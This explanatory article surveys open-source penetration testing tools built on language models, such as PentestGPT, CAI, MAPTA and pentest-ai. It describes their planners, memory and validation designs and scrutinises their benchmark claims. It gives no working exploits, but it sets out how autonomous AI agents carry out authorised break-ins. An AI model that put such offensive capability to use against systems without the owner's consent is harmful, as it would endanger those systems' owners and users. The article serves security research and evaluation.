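# Open-source language-model penetration testing tools: reported results, adoption and what they showed about AI hacking capability

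## What are these tools, and who built them?

Open-source language-model penetration testing tools use an AI system like the one behind ChatGPT to look for and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems, with the owner's permission. The first ones appeared in early 2023. Researchers, security testers and small companies have since published many more, mostly on the code-sharing website GitHub. The best known is PentestGPT; others include CAI, PentAGI, Strix, Shannon and CyberStrikeAI. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers on the subject from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 up to June.

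### Penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised simulated attack on a system to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Testers use largely the same techniques as criminals who break into systems, but the owner's consent makes the work legal.

The client also decides how much to tell the tester. In a white-box test, the tester receives the source code and design documents. In a black-box test, the tester starts with only what any outsider can reach. A grey-box test falls in between, and the tester often gets an ordinary user's login. The difference matters when comparing tools because a program that can read the code has far more information. Strix, for example, accepts either a folder of source code or a bare web address. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) limited *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a large comparison of open-source tools, to black-box testing because they regard white-box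 and black-box testing as different tasks with different inputs.

Testers usually work through a sequence of phases. Suppose the target is an online shop. In reconnaissance, the tester finds out which machines respond and on which network ports. In enumeration, they examine the services on those ports more closely to learn what software and versions are running and which pages and user accounts exist. In exploitation, they use a weakness to get something the system should not allow, such as another customer's order history or the ability to run commands on the server. In post-exploitation, after a successful break-in, they may try to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's (privilege escalation) or move from the web server to other machines on the company's network (lateral movement). Finally, they write a report for the client.

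Authors divide the phases differently. He et al. treat vulnerability scanning and reporting as separate phases, while the PentestGPT paper includes enumeration in reconnaissance. Testers also don't always work through the phases in order. A password found in a configuration file late in the test may open a service that seemed closed at the start, so the tester has to remember that service. Much of the skill lies in keeping track of such details and judging which lead to pursue next.

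People with that skill are scarce and expensive. Peng and colleagues estimate that a comprehensive test costs 2,500 to 50,000 US dollars. They also cite estimates that employers worldwide have filled only about 72% of cybersecurity positions, leaving a gap of some 2.8 million people, and that about 71% of testing projects must be finished within a week. Each test covers a system only as it is at the time, and its developers may change it soon afterwards. Demand for testing is still rising, partly because rules such as the payment card industry's security standard and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act push companies to test. Happe, who founded hackingBuddyGPT, one of the two earliest tools, writes in *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* that the shortage of skilled testers is the reason for his research.

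Long before language models, automatic scanners could check a system against a list of known flaws, but a human had to decide what to try next. *PentestGPT*, a paper by Deng, Liu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, found that language models could do several parts of the work that scanners could not. The models operated testing tools, interpreted the output and proposed a sensible next action. However, they had trouble keeping track of the whole test, and much of the engineering since then has focused on that problem.

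### Models, harnesses, copilots and agents

Each tool has a backbone model and a harness. The backbone model is the language model that does the reasoning, such as GPT-5. It is usually a commercial product that the tool accesses over the internet, and the user pays the AI company for each use. The harness is everything else: prompts, planner, memory, tool connections and checks. The harness is the part that the projects make open source.

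Users can generally change which language model a tool runs on. The interactive edition of PentestGPT works with models from seven companies and with models that run on the user's own computer. A tool can therefore improve without any change to its code when a stronger model comes out. This means a score applies only to the harness and model tested, as of the test date.

The tools also differ in how much of the work they leave to people. A copilot suggests steps for a human tester to carry out. With the original PentestGPT, the tester typed the result of each step back in. An autonomous agent chooses and carries out steps on its own. In its simplest form, hackingBuddyGPT prompts the model for one command, runs it, gives the model the output and repeats the process until it has administrator rights on the target or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

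*CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) proposed a finer scale with four levels, based on which of four tasks a program can do by itself: planning, scanning, exploiting and mitigating (applying a countermeasure).

- **Manual:** none of the four. Their example is Metasploit, a long-established toolkit of exploits.
- **LLM-assisted:** planning only, as in the original PentestGPT.
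- **Semi-automated:** everything except mitigation, as in the research systems AutoPT and VulnBot.
- **Cybersecurity AIs:** all four jobs. Their only example is CAI, their own tool.

The scale helps distinguish copilots from agents. Its top level is less informative because the scale's creators placed only their own work there, and they still expect human oversight at that level.

In version 1.0, PentestGPT's developers changed it from a copilot into an autonomous agent that hands the work to Claude Code or Codex. Both are general programming assistants that can run commands, with no security-specific harness. The older copilot remains available as a separate "legacy" mode, and the results in the 2024 paper are for that copilot.

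### Practice grounds and the XBOW benchmark

Developers test these tools on practice targets because they can't test them on strangers' computers. Most of the targets come from capture the flag (CTF), a hacking exercise in which players prove they succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. The organisers put the flag where only a successful attack should reach it, such as in a file that only the administrator can read. A scoring program then compares the submitted string with the real flag. This check is necessary because language models sometimes make up flags. In tests by Peng and colleagues, 8 of 13 open-source tools produced at least one false flag.

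Hack The Box is a commercial website that hosts deliberately vulnerable machines. Members attack them over the internet, submit the flags and earn a place in public rankings. VulnHub is a free archive of similar machines, which people download and run on their own computers. hackingBuddyGPT's developers suggest one of the VulnHub machines, Lin.Security, as a target for newcomers.

Both sites are popular with students, who often publish walkthroughs of the machines they have solved. Cipher, a research system in the survey by He and colleagues, uses a model trained on 300 walkthroughs of Hack The Box machines. The training data of general-purpose models may include many of the same pages. Solving a well-known older machine is therefore weaker evidence of hacking skill than solving a newly released one.

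The XBOW benchmark is a public set of 104 web-hacking exercises made by XBOW, a security company that sells its own autonomous penetration tester, and released in 2024. Each exercise is a small web application with a deliberate vulnerability, and a tool solves it by retrieving the flag behind that vulnerability. The applications come in containers, which are software packages that run the same way on any computer, so anyone can start a fresh copy, point a tool at it and check the answer. The exercises range from easy to hard. Some can be solved by exploiting a single mistake in how the application handles its input, while others require combining several weaknesses, or recognising a publicly catalogued flaw and building a working attack on it. Each exercise is worth just under one percentage point of the total score.

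Peng and colleagues drew their own test from this set to reduce the chance that models had already seen the answers. That protection weakens over time, because the exercises have been on the open web since 2024 and each new generation of models is trained on more recent text.

A solved exercise proves that the tool got from the outside of one application to a secret on the inside. That result is much harder to inflate than a developer's own count of "vulnerabilities found", but it covers only part of a tester's job. The exercise is known to contain a flaw, so the tool never has to conclude that an application is sound. It also doesn't have to rank its findings, explain them to a client, cross a wider company network or avoid accidentally damaging a live business. He et al. judge that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world ability, and that a simple count of successes cannot separate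 sound reasoning from adaptation to one particular test.

### The tools and their builders

Release dates for these tools are approximate, because a repository can exist for weeks before it contains working software. Ecosyste.ms, a public index of code repositories, dates PentestGPT's repository to 27 February 2023. Its entry for Strix dates that project's repository to 5 August 2025. The hackingBuddyGPT team gives 28 April 2023 as its release date, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hackingbuddygpt* entry. CAI's repository dates from about March 2025, a month before the paper. Cyber Security News, in *PentAGI*, places that tool's release in early 2025. For HexStrike AI, the best available evidence is an article by Darknet (2025), a security news site, which shows that the tool was public by September 2025.

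| Tool | First public | Builder | Kind of builder | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | February 2023 | Gelei Deng and nine co-authors, half of the team at Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Academic group | MIT |
| hackingBuddyGPT | April 2023 | Andreas Happe, Jürgen Cito and others at TU Wien, Austria | Academic group that includes professional testers | MIT |
| PentAGI | Early 2025 | VXControl | Company | MIT; separate terms for its cloud services |
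| CAI | About March 2025 | Alias Robotics, Spain | Company, with academic co-authors | Free for research; commercial use needs a paid licence |
| Strix | August 2025 | Strix | Company | Apache 2.0 |
| HexStrike AI | By September 2025 | Muhammad Osama | Individual practitioner | MIT, according to its README |

In late 2025 the company Keygraph released Shannon, and an individual developer who goes by Ed1s0nZ released CyberStrikeAI. Universities have also kept producing systems. For 2026, He et al. list Incalmo, which separates the planning model from the agents that carry out the plan, and Red-MIRROR, in which a group of agents reviews its own steps as it goes.

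HexStrike AI best fits the common description of these tools as the work of practitioners, which suits some of them much better than others. Its developer, Osama, is a security researcher who specialises in red-teaming, the imitation of real attackers. Unlike the other tools, HexStrike AI gives an existing AI agent, such as Claude, access to more than 150 security programs and relies on that agent for the reasoning.

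hackingBuddyGPT is a mixed case. Happe calls himself a "software developer gone pen-tester", and by the team's account the project began on a rainy weekend, when he wondered whether language models could hack. It grew up inside a university, though. TU Wien Informatics, in *HackingBuddyGPT goes GitHub Accelerator 2024* (2024), names a doctoral student (Happe), an associate professor and several master's students as the people who run it.

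PentestGPT came from a largely academic team. Nine of the paper's ten authors listed only universities or a public research institute as their affiliation. The tenth, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, listed both a university and Alias Robotics, a robot security company. He went on to lead CAI. Nine of the CAI paper's thirteen authors worked at Alias Robotics, so CAI is a company's product, though working testers helped try it out. Two other PentestGPT authors, Martin Pinzger and Stefan Rass, also co-wrote the CAI paper.

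The two tools are partly the work of the same people, so if their results seem to confirm each other, that confirmation is not fully independent. The survey by He and colleagues is not fully independent either, because Deng, the first author of PentestGPT, co-wrote it.

PentAGI and Strix are more clearly company projects, each with a paid service alongside the free tool. The repository page for VXControl's PentAGI credits a "PentAGI Development Team" and names no individuals in its copyright notice, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much testing experience went into the tool.

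The label "open source" also fits some of these tools only loosely. The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and even sell the code, with few conditions. Alias Robotics describes CAI as open source and free for research in its documentation, *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)*, but asks professional and commercial users to obtain a licence. The usual definition of open source rules out such limits on the purpose of use, so by that standard CAI only has public source code. HexStrike AI had a smaller licensing problem. When Joshua Berkowitz reviewed it in 2025, the repository contained no licence file, although an MIT licence was promised in the README.

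The builders also had different reasons for publishing. Happe wanted to relieve the shortage of testers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wanted to give smaller organisations tools that only rich companies and governments could otherwise afford. They also wanted to show publicly what AI systems could do in security, which they thought the companies that sell language models were understating. CAI was therefore meant from the beginning to measure AI hacking ability, and its builders already believed the official figures were too low and had a product to sell.

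## How does a language-model penetration testing tool work?

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it can't scan a network or open a web page by itself. The harness has to carry out the model's suggestions and keep a record of the test. The first version of PentestGPT kept the record but relied on a person to carry out the suggestions. Later tools do both. Without a person to notice when a model reports a break-in that never happened, some of these tools also check the model's findings.

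### PentestGPT's 2023 design

Before they built the tool, Deng and colleagues tried ordinary chatbots. An expert tester gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Google's Bard the details of a practice machine, followed the chatbot's suggestions even when they were clearly wrong, and typed back the results. In 195 trials, the most common cause of failure was lost context (74 times), followed by false commands (55).

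Models easily lost context because they can read only a limited amount of text at once, called the context window. GPT-4's window held 8,000 or 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a single program that searches for hidden web pages could produce thousands of them. Once a conversation outgrew the window, earlier findings dropped out. A bigger window would have solved only part of the problem, because the models also focused on whatever had come up most recently and kept working on one service while neglecting the others.

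The practice machine Hackable II has a file-transfer service that accepts uploads and a website that displays the same files, and breaking in requires using both. GPT-4 found the upload weakness but did not connect it to the website. PentestGPT moved back and forth between the two services and made the connection.

PentestGPT has three modules, each with its own conversation with the model. Deng and colleagues based this design on human teams, in which a lead tester keeps track of the whole test and junior testers do single tasks without needing to know the rest.

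The reasoning module acts as the lead tester. It maintains the pentesting task tree, a plain-text outline of the whole test in a nested, numbered list. The outline divides large tasks into smaller ones and gives each a status such as "completed", "failed" or "to do". For a machine with three open services, it might list an anonymous login as "completed" under file transfer, password guessing as "failed" under remote login, and a search for hidden pages as "to do" under the website.

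One round of the test goes like this:

1. The human tester reports a result, and the reasoning module updates the tree.
2. The module checks that only the leaves, the smallest tasks, have changed. One action shouldn't affect anything higher up, so any other change suggests that the model has made something up. In that case it must redo the update.
3. The module lists the tasks that are now possible, estimates how likely each one is to lead to a break-in, and picks the best.
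4. The generation module, which plays the junior tester, opens a fresh conversation for that task. It first expands the task into detailed steps, taking account of the available tools, and then writes each step as an exact command or a description of what to click.
5. The human carries out the steps. The parsing module shortens the output, and the next round begins.

On the Hack The Box machine Carrier, for example, the tree at first showed three open ports and only one possible task, identifying the services behind them. The result led to two new tasks, one for the website and one for the remote-login service. The model rated the website as more promising, and the generation module wrote instructions for scanning it.

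The tester can also question the reasoning module about its plan without changing the stored tree, and can correct the tree by hand. These corrections are important because the check in step 2 catches a model that rewrites the outline but misses a false note on a leaf. Deng and colleagues accept that their checks can't stop every error, and they regard human guidance as vital.

The tree contributed most to solving the memory problem. When Deng and colleagues removed the reasoning module, the tool completed 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version. Removing the parsing module made little difference.

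### From copilot to autonomous agent

An autonomous agent replaces the human in step 5 with a loop like hackingBuddyGPT's, and the model revises its plan after each result. The loop needs rules for when to stop, because each round costs money and a model can pursue a failing approach indefinitely.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) presents MAPTA, an open-source tool for testing websites that uses a loop of this kind. The model first lists likely weaknesses and the conditions that must hold before each is worth trying, such as being logged in. It then probes the site. When the conditions for an attack hold, it builds a minimal demonstration and specifies what should happen if the attack works. The run ends when the demonstration succeeds or the tool reaches a limit on time, money or tool calls.

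Long runs usually failed. The correlation between the number of tool calls and success was −0.66, and David and Gervais suggest stopping a run after about 40 calls, 30 cents or 300 seconds. The developers of pwnkit, another AI security-testing tool, used the same data to set a limit of 40 turns. Harder tasks probably take more calls even when an agent is making progress, so a cut-off like this saves money but also stops some runs that would have succeeded.

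Many tools also divide the work among several agents. Each agent is a separate conversation with a model, with its own instructions and tools, so several agents can share one backbone model. MAPTA has a Coordinator that plans and can delegate tasks to one or more Sandbox agents. Separate conversations keep the Sandbox agents focused, but they all work inside the same container, so a password or file that one saves is available to the others. A Validation agent tests the findings.

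In VXControl's PentAGI, an orchestrator directs three specialists. The researcher gathers information and looks up known vulnerabilities, the developer plans the attack, and the executor runs commands in isolated containers.

It is hard to tell from MAPTA's score on the XBOW benchmark whether such a division helps, because David and Gervais ran the Coordinator alone, as a single agent in a loop. They counted a retrieved flag as proof that an attack had worked. They thought one agent was enough because the exercises are fairly simple applications and come without source code. They used the full team only in white-box tests of real open-source applications.

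Autonomous tools also need a memory that outlasts a single conversation. PentAGI's memory has three layers: a long-term store that agents can search by meaning, a working context for the current task, and a history of earlier episodes. Deng and colleagues considered a similar searchable store for PentestGPT in 2023 but decided not to rely on it, because results from security tools often look nearly alike and the search tended to mix them up. The research system VulnBot instead summarises each phase of the test for the agents handling the next. These summaries take up little room but may leave out details that become important only later.

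### Checking that a finding is real

In a CTF exercise, the flag shows whether an attack worked. A real website has no flag, and a model may report a weakness because the code looks suspicious or an error message resembles one it has seen before. Developers have therefore added rules that reject a finding unless the tool can demonstrate it.

In MAPTA's full version, the Coordinator passes each demonstration to the Validation agent, which runs the attack and returns a pass or fail with evidence, such as changed data or access to private information. MAPTA counts a flaw only if it can be demonstrated. This rule can reject real flaws that appear only under different conditions. It can also accept false ones, because a sequence of steps that seems to bypass a permission check may be what the application's owner intended. David and Gervais don't promise zero false alarms, especially for flaws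 that depend on a business's own rules.

Pentest-AI, an open-source tool also known as ptai, uses a fixed program called an oracle, rather than the model, to make the final decision on each finding. Every finding starts as a candidate. The oracle repeats the exploit and runs a control, a similar request that should not expose the weakness. The finding becomes "verified" only if the exploit works again and the control does not expose the weakness.

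Suppose a website shows its administrator page to anyone whose request carries a certain label. To confirm the flaw, the oracle sends one request with the label, which should return the page, and one without it, which the site should refuse. The second request exposes false alarms from sites that answer every request with a success message. ptai saves the evidence in a file so that other people can repeat the check.

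Version 1.0 of pentest-ai rejects any verdict that does not name the oracle behind it, and it treats results from outside scanners as unproven until an oracle reproduces them. The model also has a limited role in finding flaws. It coordinates 17 agents, arranged by phase from reconnaissance to reporting, and interprets results, but a library of 60 pre-written web tests does most of the detection. These tests run even without a model.

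This makes ptai's verified findings more trustworthy than a model's unverified claims, but the tool can verify only the kinds of flaw for which someone has written an oracle. Antipov's Russian-language review from July 2026, *Обзор Pentest-AI (ptai)*, gives the developer's count of 14 vulnerability classes. Any other flaw remains a candidate, however serious, so a report with no verified findings is not evidence that an application is safe. Antipov also notes that the project was still labelled "alpha" and advises against treating it as a mature replacement for a tester's usual tools.

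### PentestGPT v2's planner

Validation catches false successes, but it doesn't stop an agent from wasting time on an unpromising attack. The 2023 task tree records what the tester has tried but doesn't measure whether a line of attack is worth continuing. PentestGPT v2, a later research design, adds such a measure.

Its designers divide the failures of earlier tools into two types. Type A failures come from missing tools or poor instructions, and ordinary engineering can fix them. Type B failures are failures of planning, such as staying too long on one idea or forgetting a password found an hour earlier. The designers trace these to a common cause: an agent can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30. Their remedy is a Task Difficulty Index, which the harness calculates for each branch of the attack:

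TDI = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- **H** is the estimated number of steps remaining. The model makes the estimate, and the harness rescales it so that the shortest active branch gets 0 and the longest gets 1. In a pilot study of 50 runs, the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but put branches in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.71). The index therefore uses only the relative values.
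- **E** is confidence in the evidence. Each finding on the path gets a score: 1.0 for a working password or control of the machine, 0.8 for a confirmed weakness with an available exploit, 0.5 for a plausible guess, such as a software version with a known flaw, and 0.3 for speculation. E is the average. A path with findings worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 has an E of 0.475.
- **C** is the share of the context window in use.
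- **S** is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch, with an adjustment that keeps one or two attempts from pushing it to 0 or 1.

The designers chose the weights by trying many combinations on 30 recorded runs. Performance varied by no more than about 3% across most combinations, so the exact weights matter little.

If the index is below 0.3, the agent tries to exploit the weakness. If it is above 0.6, the agent goes back to reconnaissance to learn more. Take a branch with H = 0.5, E = 0.8, C = 0.4 and S = 0.6:

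TDI = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.37

This value lies between the two thresholds, so the formula doesn't decide. The harness gives the model the four values and the current state of the test, and the model makes the choice and briefly justifies it. The range between the thresholds is wide enough that even if E rose to its maximum of 1.0 in this example, the index would fall only to 0.31 and the model would still decide. Much of the planning therefore depends on the backbone model's judgement.

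The index also helps decide which branch to work on next. v2 keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each branch a score:

score = promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × TDI

Promise is an estimate of how likely the branch is to succeed. N is the number of actions taken so far in the whole test, and n is the number taken on this branch. The middle term is largest for branches the agent has neglected, which counteracts the tendency to keep working on the latest idea. After each action, the harness updates the promise by adding 70% of the old value to 30% of a result score, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. One failure would lower a promise of 0.6 to 0.45.

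The harness drops a branch if its index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but re-evaluates it if the agent later finds a password that might help. This threshold is hard to reach. With 40% of the context window in use, even a branch with the longest estimated route, only speculative evidence and no successes would score 0.79. The harness therefore usually drops a branch only when the conversation has also grown long.

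v2 also differs from the 2023 design in where it keeps the tree. The harness stores it outside the model's conversation, so the model can't corrupt it by miswriting an outline. A separate database holds the machines, services, passwords, open connections and vulnerabilities found so far. When the agent works on one branch, the harness gives it the facts relevant to that branch and short summaries of the others. The designers had tested how well models followed instructions as their context windows filled up. Accuracy was 94% at moderate loads, 78% with the window 60% full and 61% at 80%. v2 therefore starts compressing its context at 40%.

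These changes made the agent quicker to try other approaches. On 13 practice machines, v2 explored 7.8 branches on average, compared with 3.2 for the older PentestGPT, and it changed direction after about 5 steps instead of 12. On a machine called Falafel, the older tool obtained scrambled passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. v2 gave up on cracking, looked for other ways past the login page and found a flaw in how the site compared passwords.

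But the planner failed on PlayerTwo, a machine that uses a custom game protocol with no public documentation. v2 tried three times, classified the branch as intractable and dropped it, although that branch was the way into the machine. The index can't distinguish an impossible path from an unfamiliar one, because both produce repeated failures. Tree search may also not transfer well to other tools. In April 2026, pwnkit's developers tested their own version and found it was the only component that made results worse.

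### The 2026 release

"PentestGPT v2" is the name of the research design, but the software most people download is version 1.0. A listing on dev.co dates release 1.0.0 to 24 December 2025, and the developers have continued to change the code since.

The tool that Deng and colleagues were distributing in August 2026 works in fixed stages, each passing its findings to the next. In its default mode, for CTF exercises, it does reconnaissance, then exploitation, and then writes a walkthrough of the solution. In its penetration-testing mode, it finds the systems, identifies vulnerabilities and writes a report. Within each stage, Claude Code or Codex runs the security tools and decides what to try, so a plain coding agent now does the work that PentestGPT once split between its generation module and a human. The stages may add little. When PentestGPT's developers compared the staged version with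 a single agent, the staged version succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts and the single agent in 22.

The legacy mode keeps the 2023 design's three modules and task tree, but Deng and colleagues have updated it so that users can choose a different model for each module.

The repository also contains a newer framework, which PentestGPT's developers describe as the maintained autonomous version. Its Supervisor agent reads a summary of the test and selects one task, which its Executor agent carries out. Both agents start each turn with a fresh conversation, and ordinary code saves the results in a database. The code accepts a piece of evidence only if it matches, character for character, part of the output from a command or tool that the agent ran. This stops a model from using invented output as evidence, but it can still draw the wrong conclusion from genuine output. The developers say that tests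 without a flag need a separate check for such errors.

Neither autonomous version appears to contain v2's planner. The documentation for the staged pipeline describes no attack tree or difficulty index. The newer framework keeps no list of speculative tasks for a tree search to rank, and it lacks the service v2 uses to look up security documentation. Like v2, it stores facts in a database outside the conversation. The only task tree documented in the download is the 2023 text outline, in the legacy mode. v2's code is in a separate, anonymous repository, so its results are not evidence of how well the downloadable tool performs.

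The newer framework also still has memory problems. To keep the Supervisor's summary short, the code includes only open tasks, the four most recently closed tasks and a selection of earlier findings. Older work can drop out, and the Supervisor may then order the same discovery again. The developers call this the main performance problem they have demonstrated.

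## What did PentestGPT report about its own performance?

PentestGPT's developers have published results for the original copilot, version 1.0 and the v2 research design. Their best-known figure, from the 2024 paper, is a 228.6% increase in task completion. It compares PentestGPT running on GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 running alone, so the increase reflects both the tool and the better model.

### The 182-sub-task benchmark

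Deng and colleagues built their test from 13 practice machines on Hack The Box and VulnHub, of which seven were easy, four medium and two hard. Earlier benchmarks tended to score only the final break-in, so the researchers divided the standard solution for each machine into sub-tasks to give credit for partial progress. Each sub-task is either one activity from an official guide to security testing, such as network discovery or password cracking, or the exploitation of one type of weakness. Three certified penetration testers then attacked the machines independently and wrote up their solutions, and the researchers adjusted the list because some machines had more than one way in. The final list has 182 sub-tasks.

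This scoring is more informative than a count of solved machines, but also more generous, because a tool gets credit for scanning the ports of a machine it never breaks into. The benchmark contains no secure machines, so it can't measure how often a tool reports a flaw that doesn't exist.

Certified testers typed in the commands and were told to follow the model exactly and add no ideas of their own, with two exceptions. They could correct a command that failed because the model had learned an older version of a program. If a step needed a graphical interface, they used their own expertise to carry it out and described the result in words. Deng and colleagues don't report how often either exception applied, or how often testers used PentestGPT's option to correct the task tree. The scores therefore measure the model's decisions when a skilled person carries them out. The researchers banned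 general-purpose vulnerability scanners, which would have done some of the model's work.

In the table, each cell gives the number of machines solved, followed by the number of sub-tasks completed.

| Setup | Easy (7 machines, 77 sub-tasks) | Medium (4 machines, 71 sub-tasks) | Hard (2 machines, 34 sub-tasks) | Total (13 machines, 182 sub-tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1; 24 | 0; 13 | 0; 5 | 1; 42 |
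| GPT-4 alone | 4; 52 | 1; 27 | 0; 8 | 5; 87 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-3.5 | 2; 31 | 0; 14 | 0; 5 | 2; 50 |
| PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 6; 69 | 2; 57 | 0; 12 | 8; 138 |

Google's Bard, which the researchers could test only on its own, solved two easy machines and completed 50 sub-tasks.

PentestGPT helped most on the medium machines, where it raised the number of sub-tasks GPT-4 completed from 27 to 57. That fits the purpose of the task tree, since these machines often require a tester to combine findings from different services. On the hard machines, it added only four sub-tasks and didn't solve any of the machines. Deng and colleagues explain that their design doesn't give the model any new knowledge of vulnerabilities, while hard machines may require the tester to modify existing tools. PentestGPT also couldn't interpret images, and it struggled to write detailed exploit code. It could collect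 people's names from a website but didn't turn them into a list of likely passwords.

### What the 228.6% figure means

The 228.6% increase comes from the totals in the table. PentestGPT with GPT-4 completed 138 sub-tasks, or 76% of the benchmark, while GPT-3.5 alone completed 42, or 23%.

Comparing PentestGPT with GPT-4 alone is fairer, because it keeps the model the same. Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT completed 138 sub-tasks and GPT-4 alone completed 87, a gain of 58.6%. Earlier in the paper, however, they report 95 sub-tasks for GPT-4 alone on the same benchmark, which would make the gain 45%. They don't explain why the GPT-4 counts differ, but the two may come from separate rounds of testing.

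PentestGPT's share of the headline increase depends on whether the tool or the model upgrade is counted first. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without the tool added 45 sub-tasks, and PentestGPT then added another 51. In the opposite order, PentestGPT added only 8, and the switch to GPT-4 added 88. The tool was of little use until the model was good enough to maintain the task tree and act on it.

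PentestGPT's website repeats the 228.6% figure and lists task completion of 35% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-4 and 80% for PentestGPT. Going from 35% to 80% is a 129% increase, not 228.6%. The 35% for GPT-3.5 is also well above the 23% in the paper.

The researchers also used GPT-4 in an ablation experiment, which removed PentestGPT's modules one at a time. Without the reasoning module, the tool completed 74 sub-tasks, fewer than GPT-4 completed alone. The researchers think this was because the other modules' long outputs cluttered the conversation. The tool completed 100 sub-tasks without the generation module and 115 without the parsing module. The researchers describe the loss from removing the parsing module as slight, but the tool completed 23 fewer sub-tasks than the full version and solved six machines instead of eight.

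### Live machines and competition rankings

Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on ten machines still active on Hack The Box, five easy and five medium, to reduce the chance that the model had already seen the solutions. They made five attempts at each machine and counted it as solved if at least one attempt retrieved the administrator's flag.

The PentestGPT paper gives three different totals for the Hack The Box machines the tool solved: four in the introduction, five in the discussion of the results and six at the foot of the results table. The results for the individual machines support five, of which four were easy and one was medium. PentestGPT succeeded in 17 of its 50 attempts, or 34%. Sau was the only machine it solved in every attempt. It failed all five attempts at Topology, an easy machine that 4,500 Hack The Box users had solved.

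The model fees totaled $131.50. Deng and colleagues give an average of $21.90 per target, which is the total divided by six. The fees came to $26.30 for each of the five machines solved, including the fees for failed attempts. These figures exclude the wages of the person who had to operate the tool.

PentestGPT also attempted picoMini, a capture-the-flag competition with 21 challenges. It solved nine, but none of the eight worth more than 250 points. It scored 1,400 points and placed 24th of 248 teams. (The paper's introduction gives the score as 1,500, but the nine solved challenges add up to 1,400.) PentestGPT again had five attempts at each challenge, and by then the organisers had opened the challenges to the public for practice.

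Another claim is that PentestGPT ranks in the top 1% of Hack The Box's 670,000 members. This is unconfirmed, and the 2024 paper contains no such ranking. The project's website advertises a global rank of 900 on Hack The Box, which would be well inside the top 1%, but gives no date, model or conditions. Even a confirmed ranking would be weak evidence of the tool's skill, because the membership total presumably includes many people who never solved a machine, which makes the top 1% much easier to reach than it would be among active players. If the rank dates from when PentestGPT worked as a copilot, a person and the tool earned it together.

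### Version 1.0 on the XBOW benchmark

Deng and colleagues report that the autonomous version of PentestGPT, released in December 2025, solved 90 of the 104 exercises in the XBOW benchmark (86.5%).

They don't name the backbone model for that run. It was probably one of Anthropic's Claude models, because dev.co reports that version 1.0 was built on Claude Code, and Deng and colleagues still listed support for other companies' models as "in progress" in early 2026. They also don't state how many attempts each exercise got. The program that ran the benchmark had an option to retry failed exercises, and a score that includes retries is closer to pass@2 than to pass@1.

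AI Nexus, a third-party website, hosts a copy of the project's notes that also gives costs. The 90 solved exercises cost about $100 in total, averaging $1.11 and 6.1 minutes each. The medians were much lower, at 42 cents and 3.3 minutes, so a few difficult exercises accounted for much of the cost. These figures exclude the 14 failures, which may well have been among the longest and most expensive runs.

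The developers now call the 86.5% figure a "historical research result" and don't promise that the current software will match it. They have also moved the benchmark program and the archived results out of the main repository, so people can't repeat the test using only the PentestGPT download.

### PentestGPT v2

In February 2026, Deng, Liu and colleagues published results for v2, the design with the difficulty index, in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* They tested v2, which ran its own commands, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as the backbone model. Each model ran with and without "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at greater length before acting.

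PentestGPT v2's highest score on the XBOW benchmark was 91%, with Opus 4.5 in thinking mode. That was the best of three runs, which averaged 89%. With thinking on, v2 scored 85% with GPT-5.2 and 79% with Gemini 3 Pro. With thinking off, the scores ranged from 76% to 81%. The best run failed nine exercises. Four required extracting data slowly by timing the website's responses, and five required unusual combinations of attacks.

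On the 13 machines from the 2024 benchmark, v2 took full control of 12 with either GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 in thinking mode. The 12 included Joker and Falafel, the two hard machines the original tool had failed on. The exception was PlayerTwo, which has an undocumented game protocol.

The third test used Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a practice version of a company's Windows network. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation. GOAD has five computers, and an attacker usually has to chain 5 to 10 steps, such as stealing a password on one computer and using it to log in to the next. v2 took over the same four of the five computers in all three runs. It missed the forest root domain controller, the server at the top of the network's hierarchy, because it found a way in but ran out of tokens before finishing. A real attacker would want that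 server most, which a count of four out of five doesn't reflect.

Deng and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 in thinking mode to measure how much each component contributed. They started with a simple agent that had only a command line and added components one at a time. The tool layer gives the model a standard way to operate each of 38 security programs, checks the model's inputs and lets it look up documentation.

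| Configuration | XBOW benchmark | 2024 benchmark (13 machines) | GOAD (5 computers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tool layer and planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tool layer, planner and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer helped most on the short XBOW exercises and didn't help on GOAD, where the planner and the memory each raised the number of compromised computers by one. These results support the designers' view that most failures come from missing tools on short tasks and from poor planning on long ones, though the GOAD evidence is a difference of only two computers. Because the components were added cumulatively, the experiment doesn't show what the planner or the memory would contribute without the tool layer.

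In the first row, the simple agent took over 8 of the 13 machines, as many as the complete 2024 tool did with GPT-4 and a certified tester operating it.

v2 was also cheap to run. With GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the median XBOW exercise cost 18 cents and took about three minutes. A machine from the 2024 benchmark cost $4.20 and took 42 minutes, and a full GOAD run cost $28.50 and took about three hours.

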